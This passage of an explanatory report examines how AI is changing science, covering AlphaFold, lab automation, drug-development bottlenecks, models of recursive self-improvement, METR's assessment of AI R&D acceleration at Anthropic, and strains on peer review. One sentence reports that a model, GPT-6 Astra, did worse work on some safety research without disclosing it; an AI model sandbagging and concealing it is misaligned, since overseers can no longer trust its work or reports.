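The laboratory completed six rounds in six months, although each reaction took less than a day. GPT-5's thinking can account for very little of those six months. The laboratory probably spent much of the remaining time running so many plates, fixing the solutions and waiting for new ingredients.

Scientists also set the limits in other closed-loop experiments. In three sessions totalling more than 50 hours at the synchrotron, Luthra's team used separate AI agents to operate the instrument, analyse the data and choose the next measurement. One scientist set the goals and changed them during the work. The language models interpreted these instructions, but existing scientific software did the calculations. An AI-assisted audit of the logs found that about half of the decisions drew on input from another participant, human or AI.

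Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent choose measurements in a chemistry laboratory but required authorisation for anything that changed the state of the equipment or samples. Chemists who checked the experiments it flagged as failed found that it was correct, and its ranking of oxidants matched the one from a conventional program. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that such systems can automate parts of the experimental cycle in a limited set-up, which is well short of working unattended as a general scientist.

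### What AlphaFold changed

These examples show what AI can do in one laboratory. AlphaFold is the best evidence of how AI affects a whole field, because its predictions became available to everyone almost at once, in July 2021, earlier than most other AI tools. Before then, determining a single protein structure could take months or years and cost $100,000 or more.

Even so, laboratories kept solving structures by experiment at the same pace as before. Hill and Stein found that more than 60% of the structures from early 2024, near the end of the study period, came from data collected after the release, so the laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

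AlphaFold changed how researchers worked out protein structures. About three quarters of the structures came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. The last step is much easier with a similar structure to start from, and an AlphaFold prediction can serve as one. For proteins without any similar experimental structure, the share that researchers solved from such a starting point rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half. AlphaFold does little to help researchers grow crystals or get time at a synchrotron, which may be one reason the total number of structures barely changed.

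Researchers also had good reasons to keep doing experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug developer may need to know its shape with a drug attached. A weaker reason may be that specialists simply prefer the work they are trained to do.

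The effect on other basic research was much larger. Only about 8% of the proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so researchers learned a lot from the predictions about the other 92% and very little about the 8%. This makes the release a natural experiment, in which an outside event affects one group and largely spares another. Hill and Stein compared how fast research on the two groups grew, leaving out papers about structure itself. Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by an average of 16 to 25% relative to research on the others, depending on how they counted papers. By 2024, the relative increase was 35 to 40%.

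One such paper came from Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold's predicted structure for a little-known protein, Tmem81, helped her team work out that the protein might combine with two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg. Further experiments supported the idea.

AlphaFold probably caused the rise, because research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates before 2021, and by 2024 papers on the unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often. But a relative rise does not show that total research increased by that much, because scientists may have moved from one group of proteins to the other.

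Hill and Stein have so far found no increase in early drug development for proteins with newly predicted structures, as measured by published tests of whether candidate molecules bind to a protein. The data are noisy and omit much of drug companies' private work, so a modest rise could have gone undetected. A lack of targets is unlikely to be the reason, since by one estimate they cite, drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein suggest that researchers first need to learn what the less familiar proteins do in disease, which takes years of work with cells and animals.

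Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than other researchers. The Innovation Growth Lab published their report, *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, in December 2025. Their finding need not contradict Hill and Stein's, because Hill and Stein counted structures across the whole field. Suppose ten laboratories each solve ten structures a year. Five adopt AlphaFold and rise to 12, while the other five fall to eight. The users now solve 50% more structures than the others, but the total is still 100.

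The users may also have been more productive or better funded to begin with. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar histories but acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The Innovation Growth Lab had support from Google DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, and says it kept full control of the analysis. It found that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, but that the researchers who used AlphaFold saw no such increase overall.

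A much larger reported effect turned out to be unusable. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a company that had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and obtained 39% more patents. In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it "has no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public discussion. Many people had cited it by then, and its figures still appear in older articles. Outsiders could not check the company's records the way anyone can download the protein archive and recount its structures.

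### Hands, beams, animals and patients

In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong et al., February 2026). The trial tested models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger. The result also may not apply to trained scientists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from advice. Still, a written explanation of how to handle cells cannot replace practice, and a better model may not change that much.

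Large instruments also delay research because they take years to build. Engineers began building LIGO, the American observatory for gravitational waves, in 1994, and it made its first detection in 2015. Software descended from Melvin has since found a layout that would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive, according to Quanta Magazine. The extra sensitivity would have been very valuable, but engineers would still have had to build the observatory.

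At a synchrotron, researchers compete for beam time and must have a usable sample ready when their turn comes. In Hill and Stein's data, a typical team then took another 11 months to go from collecting its data to depositing the structure. Some of that time goes on analysis and writing, which AI should be able to speed up.

In medicine, the time needed to study animals and patients limits how fast research can go. If regulators want to know what six months of treatment does to rats, the study takes at least six months. Trials in people also need time for recruitment and follow-up. Suppose a trial needs 600 patients, and 50 hospitals each enrol one a month. Recruitment takes a year, and if doctors must follow every patient for two years, the results arrive after three years. An AI system that searched medical records and doubled the recruitment rate would save six months. A drug with twice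 the effect would need only about a quarter as many patients, which would save nine months. In both cases the two years of follow-up remain, unless an earlier measure, such as a blood test, can reliably stand in for the final outcome.

The table gives an estimate of how much time perfect design would save overall for a drug that takes 12 years to develop. Hill and Stein say a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years. The split between stages, and the share of each stage spent on design and analysis, are assumptions.

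| Stage | Total time | Design and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and confirming a target | 1.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Finding and improving a molecule | 2 years | 1 year |
| Animal and safety tests | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| Trials in people | 6.5 years | 0.6 years |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 0.2 years |
| Total | 12 years | 2.5 years |

If design and analysis took no time, the drug would arrive after 9.5 years, 1.26 times as fast. Even if everything before the human trials happened instantly, it would still take 7.5 years, only 1.6 times as fast, because the remaining steps are a bottleneck.

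Better design could matter more by reducing failures. If one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches patients and AI raises this to one in five, the same number of trials produces twice as many new medicines, although none of them arrives sooner. The calculated limit therefore applies more to how quickly AI can deliver a particular drug than to how many drugs a decade of research could produce.

### Can simulation and robots remove the delays?

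Optimists reply that physical limits are less fixed than they look, because robots can run thousands of experiments at once. Ginkgo's robots tested 29,527 recipes in six months. A person testing 20 a day, 250 days a year, would need almost six years to do the same. Robots can greatly increase how much researchers learn in a day, at least when samples are small and cheap and the result is easy to measure, even though they can't make a 20-hour reaction finish in two hours.

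Choosing measurements well can also save scarce beam time. Measuring 10,000 points on a sample at ten seconds each takes almost 28 hours. If a Gaussian process can find the interesting region after 1,000 points, the job takes less than three hours, and the next team can start a day earlier.

Simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. Melvin would have been useless if researchers had to build and test each arrangement it proposed. DeBardeleben notes that a simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach an instrument, but only once researchers have tested it against real measurements. AlphaFold is the clearest success of this kind. It was trained on decades of experimentally determined protein structures, which cost about $20 billion to produce, according to Quanta Magazine. Few fields have comparable data. In the others, the quickest way to get a good simulation may be to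 spend several years collecting data from experiments run by robots.

Clinical trials are the hardest case because no simulation can yet reliably predict what a new drug will do in a human body. But their length depends on rules and urgency as well as biology. Saquinavir treats HIV by blocking protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. In 1995 it became the first HIV protease inhibitor approved in the United States, only six years after researchers first published the enzyme's structure. Regulators had created faster routes to approval because people were dying of AIDS. Saquinavir took six years less than the 12-year example, which is more than twice the time that instant design would save.

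## AI that improves AI, and whether a sudden jump could follow

When AI helps an AI researcher rather than, say, a biologist, the discovery may be a better way to build AI. The improved AI can then do more of the research behind the next model. AI companies call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. If it became strong enough, it could produce a capability jump, a large rise in what AI can do within months.

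AI research is well suited to a loop in which AI improves AI, because its experiments are computer programs. But testing an idea often means training a model, and every company has a limited supply of chips.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

AI models improve because companies use more computing power and researchers find methods that get more out of the same chips. Effective compute combines the two. In a 2025 survey, METR defined it as the computing power that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its methods are twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

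A simple equation describes how fast the efficiency of the methods, A, grows:

g = g₀ · L^α · C^(1−α) / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of A, and g₀ is the starting value of g. L is the amount of research labour, human and AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. A, L and C all start at 1. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to experiments. The exponent β describes how much harder each improvement is than the last. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same labour and experiments produce.

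Once AI does nearly all the research, better methods also mean more labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or better ones. If L rises in proportion to A while computing power stays fixed, the equation becomes:

g = g₀ · A^(α−β)

The loop speeds up when α is larger than β and slows down when β is larger. In the table, the first doubling of A always takes 12 months.

| Weight of labour (α) | Rising difficulty (β) | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
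|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 0.75 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 24 months | 25 years |

Ten doublings make the methods about 1,000 times as efficient. With β at 0.75, that takes 5 years if computing power does not limit experiments (α = 1), but 25 years if labour and experiments matter equally (α = 0.5). In the first row, the tenth doubling would take about three days. Training a large model takes much longer, so a real loop would slow down before then.

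The table leaves out the growth of computing power. Companies keep buying chips, which run more AI researchers and more experiments, so even the loop in the last row might not fade. On the other hand, the equation assumes that extra labour can make up for scarce computing power without limit. If the two combine as a harmonic mean with equal weights, as in the stricter cases of Jones's bottleneck model, unlimited labour can at most double the rate at which methods improve. People also do much of the work for now, which weakens the loop because their number does not rise with A.

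### How much of the research AI already does

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In October 2026, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

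An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company judged success between January and July. An AI classifier reviewed the agents' work, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of whether it succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the result if failures are harder to confirm than successes. Agents still needed a lot of help on longer tasks, with people intervening at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

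The doubling since March may overstate how much the agents improved, because researchers also changed which tasks they handed over. Suppose agents receive only the two types of task with known success rates. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success rises from 30% to 47%, even though the agents are no better at either type. The 46% also covers only delegated tasks, and researchers have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to fail. Agents were doing hardly any high-level planning in August.

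Other figures measure activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The Rundown AI reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. Eight hours of agent work on a hopeless idea still counts as a workday. OpenAI's researchers were also running a record number of experiments each, but they had more computing power than before. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

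Anthropic's count of code has a similar problem. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, nevertheless calculates that the eightfold increase implies that each researcher's effective output more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

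AI also appears to have begun contributing ideas. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' research judgment. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Capable AI researchers may still be unreliable, since OpenAI found in November that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing this.

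### METR's study of Anthropic

A better test of the loop is whether AI models are improving faster. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it internal measurements of training progress, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the method in detail. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that rate, a year brings as much improvement as 23 months did before.

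The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow just before the increase, which would exaggerate it.

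METR had other evidence, and most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Readers cannot check this judgment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic gave a plausible reason, which was that the redacted details could help other developers speed up their own work.

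The cause is even less certain than the size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. METR thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the increase over the old rate. If so, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

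To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If growth in computing power produced between a third and a half of the earlier progress and has not sped up since, methods must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the total. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because of the uncertainty. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that the labour gain today may be about tenfold.

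In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. The two figures are close, but neither is reliable. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and programmers in METR's earlier trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up. Still, if AI labour really is making methods improve almost three times as fast, limited computing power slows AI research less than the harmonic mean implies.

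METR's result compares average speeds over two periods, so it does not show whether the loop is compounding. A single lasting rise in speed could give the same ratio as a speed that is still increasing. The newest internal models made a lasting change look more likely than a brief jump. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, adds that METR found no shortage of computing power or data holding Anthropic back. METR also understood that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although staff described early signs of it doing so.

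### From faster AI research to all of science

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse extended the argument to other sciences in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort AI could supply grows about 25-fold. They get the second figure by multiplying two trends. Running a model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power each year, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold.

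Suppose AI now supplies 1% as much research effort as people do. If its effort grew 25-fold a year, it would catch up with people in about 17 months, and a year later it would supply 25 times as much as they do. Total research effort would then grow at roughly AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold over a century. Fitting that century of progress into a decade also requires research to run ten times as fast from the start. If ten times the effort gives ten times the speed, effort must reach about 500 times its present level by the end of the decade. On these trends, AI would reach that level about two years after matching people. This argument does not depend on the loop speeding up, because it extends trends that already existed in 2025, though a strong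 loop would shorten the wait.

The argument is weakest where it treats extra copies of a model as extra researchers. The tenfold fall in cost applies to things a model can already do. If a model cannot tell which questions are worth asking, a million copies of it may work on the same poor questions, and OpenAI's researchers still see weaknesses in this kind of judgment. The argument would be much stronger if that judgment improved.

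### Computing power, experiments and adoption

Computing power could limit both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they run. In August, security restrictions made OpenAI's Astra models harder to work with. The computing power that researchers gave to those models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed. Researchers evidently had other uses for it, which is a small sign of how scarce computing power is. METR found that computing power was not holding Anthropic back, which makes a sudden stop less likely, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. A company with enough chips for today's research can also run short if its AI researchers multiply 25-fold in a year.

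Outside AI and mathematics, physical experiments are the larger obstacle. In the example of a 12-year drug project, instant design and analysis saved only two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to eventually get around this by designing robots that build laboratories, factories and more robots, which could multiply the number of experiments. But today's industry would have to build the first of those robots and factories, at close to today's speed, so the argument is stronger for the second decade than for the first few years.

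Then people have to adopt the results. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, among other things, what would happen to society if AI progress became three times as fast. The superforecasters thought that extreme effects, such as world energy use doubling in a year, would remain very unlikely, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. The experts thought such effects were much more likely. With so few participants, the survey mainly shows that the disagreement is about what happens after AI improves. The limits on experiments and adoption are strong reasons to doubt a century of progress across all sciences within a few years, but much weaker reasons to doubt a jump in AI itself.

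### The first months of a jump, seen from outside

A capability jump could begin months before the public can use the model behind it. Employees would already be using that model to develop its successor, while public benchmark tables still stopped at the previous generation. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there had been a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Scores from unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

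Company reports may not give a clear warning either. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, although it privately thought a larger speedup was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the danger of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

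When a model scores unexpectedly high, outsiders have to work out why. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to do this for Claude Mythos Preview. The article considers whether the model simply used more computing power, since leaks suggested it belonged to a new and larger class. In that case, progress might soon return to a slower pace. Anthropic might also have tuned the model to the benchmarks it uses internally.

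Different indices can rate the same models differently. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and work by agents, and Epoch AI's to advanced mathematics. Todd prefers to watch METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

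The first clear signs might therefore appear in fields where results can be checked quickly. OpenAI's mathematical papers of October 2026 came from a model that the public could not use, and mathematicians learned what it could do by reading its proofs. A larger jump might produce a burst of proofs and working software in several fields at once, followed by new models at shorter intervals. Hospitals would look the same as before, since even a drug that the new model had designed in its first week would not yet have reached patients.

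## How more papers can bring less progress

The best-known case for the slowdown scenario comes from two computer scientists at Princeton University, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*

In "Could AI Slow Science?", Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling roughly every 13 years, but progress stayed level or slowed on the measures they collect. They conclude that a shortage of papers isn't holding science back. They suspect the limits are scientists' finite attention and a career system that rewards publishing a lot. If so, a tool that speeds up the production of papers would make the bottleneck worse.

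They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a tollbooth. Cars reach the booth sooner, but it still lets through the same number per hour, so the queue grows. A longer queue does not by itself reduce the number of cars that get through, so progress would fall only if something else also went wrong. For example, weak papers might crowd out good ones, scientists might converge on the same topics, or errors might spread faster than anyone corrects them.

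The argument also depends on why progress slowed. If scientists have already made the easy discoveries, further progress takes more research effort, which AI can supply. If they are publishing too much, AI will make the slowdown worse. Kapoor and Narayanan think the shortage of easy discoveries is at most part of the explanation, because new tools and new fields keep producing fresh easy questions. That is a fair point about science as a whole, but chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going, and a glut of papers is probably not the reason.

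### When weak papers crowd out good ones

A hypothetical journal has referees who can review 100 papers a month. Authors submit 90, nine of them important, and the referees review them all. AI then lets authors write 50% more papers, and the referees review them in order of arrival.

| | Before AI | With AI, none of the extra papers important | With AI, extra papers as good as the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
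| Papers submitted per month | 90 | 135 | 135 |
| Papers reviewed per month | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Important papers reviewed per month | 9 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Papers waiting after a year | 0 | 420 | 420 |

If none of the extra papers are important, output rises by half while the number of important papers that get through falls by a quarter. After a year, a new paper waits more than four months for its turn. The number of important papers getting through would not fall if about 7% of the extra papers were important, compared with 10% of the old ones. Crowding therefore does harm only if the extra papers are clearly worse and editors cannot tell which ones they are. An editor who could spot the 35 weakest papers at a glance would leave the referees with 100, including all nine important ones.

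Polished writing used to help editors judge papers, because it was a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that AI has made this sign misleading. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To learn what AI-assisted text looks like, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They counted an author as an AI user from the first paper whose abstract matched the AI pattern.

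After adopting AI, authors posted 36% to 60% more papers than similar authors who had not, depending on the preprint server. The gain reached 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, many of whom write in a second language.

The team then scored how complex each preprint's writing was, based on the length of words and sentences, and checked which preprints a journal or conference had published by June 2024. Preprints with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference followed the same pattern.

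The study cannot prove that AI caused the rise in output. An author who happens to write several papers in a short period gives the detector more chances to flag one, so a productive period can look like the effect of adopting AI. Referees may also have marked papers down for sounding like a chatbot.

Other data suggest that the extra papers are not much worse. According to ProMarket's *GenAI is already boosting scientific output we should embrace it* (2026), researchers who used generative AI published 36% more papers in 2024 than comparable researchers who did not, in journals with a 2% higher impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles). But this comparison leaves out rejected papers, which also take up referees' time.

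Readers face a similar problem after publication. Kapoor and Narayanan cite work by Johan Chu and James Evans, who found that when a field publishes very many new papers, scientists keep citing papers that are already famous. Even a good new idea then has less chance of becoming widely known.

### Submissions and referees in 2026

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv, the largest preprint server, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

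On 1 October arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that October's total was another record, at 42,152. But October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. Avasthi (2026) objects to the policy because it makes the amount of science entering the record each month depend on how much time volunteer moderators have.

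Conferences have coped with the rise in submissions by recruiting more reviewers. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that submissions to NeurIPS, another AI conference, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. NeurIPS had 21,921 technical reviewers in 2025, so if each paper needs four reviews, each reviewer has to write about four. The number of reviewers can therefore grow with the number of papers, at least in a field that is growing quickly, though many of the new reviewers are probably less experienced.

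Some journals have not kept up with submissions. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a paper on bioinformatics software without reviewing it because it had more submissions than it could handle. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months and was declining more review requests than ever. *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026) describes the pool of reviewers as shrinking while submissions surge.

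This pressure tempts referees to let AI write their reviews. Verma notes that graduate students and other early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, unpaid and on top of a heavy workload. Some scholarly organisations have banned or tightly restricted AI in peer review, but these rules are hard to enforce because a referee can paste a manuscript into a chatbot at home.

### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

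*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026), is the largest study of AI's effect on the range of research. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the papers that built on them engaged with one another 22% less.

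The team trained a language model called BERT to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. Experts then labelled 220 papers from each field without seeing the model's results. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged papers that used AI and the share of AI papers that the model flagged. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. It would miss a paper if a scientist used a chatbot for the work without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

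To measure breadth, a second model converted each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which act like coordinates on a map where papers on similar topics lie close together. The team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field, found the centre c of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i, and KE is knowledge extent. They repeated this 1,000 times in each field. Because one unusual paper can determine a sample's result, they also measured how evenly the papers were spread over the map. The AI papers were again more concentrated.

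Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. If n papers cite a work and there are k citations among them, engagement is:

EG = 2k / [n(n − 1)]

Ten papers form 45 pairs, so nine citations among them give an engagement of 20%. A score 22% lower would mean about seven citations. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many scientists do research around the same popular result without responding to one another. This can lead several teams to do nearly the same work.

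The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not mean that the range of science as a whole shrank by that much. For that to happen, scientists would have to leave other topics for the ones that suit AI. Hao and colleagues think this is a real danger because AI works best where data are plentiful, and because scientists who use it are rewarded with citations and faster promotion. But they also found some evidence against it, since the papers that cite an AI paper cover a range about 3% wider than those that cite a comparable paper without AI.

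The productivity figures are even harder to interpret, because strong scientists may be more likely to use AI. They tend to have more money, better data and more students who can program. In their career data, Hao and colleagues also count anyone who has published at least one AI paper as an AI user, which gives prolific scientists more chances to qualify. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, someone with five papers would have a 4% chance of counting as a user, and someone with 50 papers a 31% chance. Users would then look far more productive even if AI had no effect. The productivity gap remained when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

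Two other studies found that AI work clusters around similar topics or ideas. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers research from 2004 to 2024, reports that AI-based work concentrates on fewer topics and relies more on existing frameworks. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas. The ideas were more alike than human papers in the same area, and closer to the agents' starting papers than people's later work was. In practice, a scientist would choose among such ideas, which could undo some of the clustering.

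The evidence from science as a whole is more reassuring. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much the vocabularies of random pairs of papers from each year differed. The average difference hardly changed in physics and mathematics. It fell steadily in computer science, but the fall began long before ChatGPT. It also seemed to fall sharply in the health and life sciences after 2022, but most of that fall disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases, such as licensing statements, that journals had been adding to papers.

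This does not contradict Hao and colleagues, because the study did not separate AI papers from the rest, and a small cluster of similar papers would barely affect the average. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI users read slightly more broadly: they were about 12% more likely to cite books, and they cited somewhat newer and less famous papers. AlphaFold also drew biologists towards proteins that few people had studied. So there is fairly good evidence that AI papers cluster, but little evidence yet that science as a whole has narrowed.

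### How errors spread

A wrong result does more damage when other scientists build on it. Suppose each paper relies on two earlier ones, 5% of papers contain a serious error of their own, and a paper is also wrong if either of its sources is wrong. Then 95% of papers are right in the first generation, 86% in the second, and 70% in the third. If AI doubled the error rate to 10%, only 48% of the third generation would be right. Real science does better because people notice some errors, but they miss more when there is more to check.

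Kapoor and Narayanan found that older kinds of machine learning had already led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A common mistake is to let information from the test data leak into the training data, which is like giving students the exam questions in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a review of more than 400 papers that used AI to diagnose COVID-19, which found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

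Peer review rarely catches such mistakes because referees do not usually check the code and often could not. The essay cites a study of 1,800 biomedical papers that included a promise to share data and code, and in 93% of cases the researchers did not share them. Even simple software causes lasting trouble. A 2016 study found Excel errors in one in five genetics papers, for example because the program had turned the gene name Septin 2 into the date 2 September.

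*When AI Meets Science* found that journals retract AI-based papers more often than others. This could mean that AI-based papers contain more errors, but it could also mean that people examine them more closely.

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI can also lead scientists to believe they understand more than they do. The team searching for an antibiotic may think it knows why some compounds kill the bacterium just because its AI model accurately predicts which ones do. If the model can test thousands of hypotheses of one kind, the team may forget the kinds the model cannot test. The team may also treat the model as neutral, although people chose its training data.

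A whole field can share these illusions if everyone uses similar models. Messeri and Crockett call the result a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single crop and can lose everything to one disease. They are warning about how people think, and they don't measure how often this happens. Their warning is most convincing where an AI's predictions are good enough that nobody sees a need to question them.

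### Is progress really slowing?

The case for a slowdown assumes that somebody can measure progress, and every available measure has problems. One of the best known, which Michael Park and colleagues used, calls a paper disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

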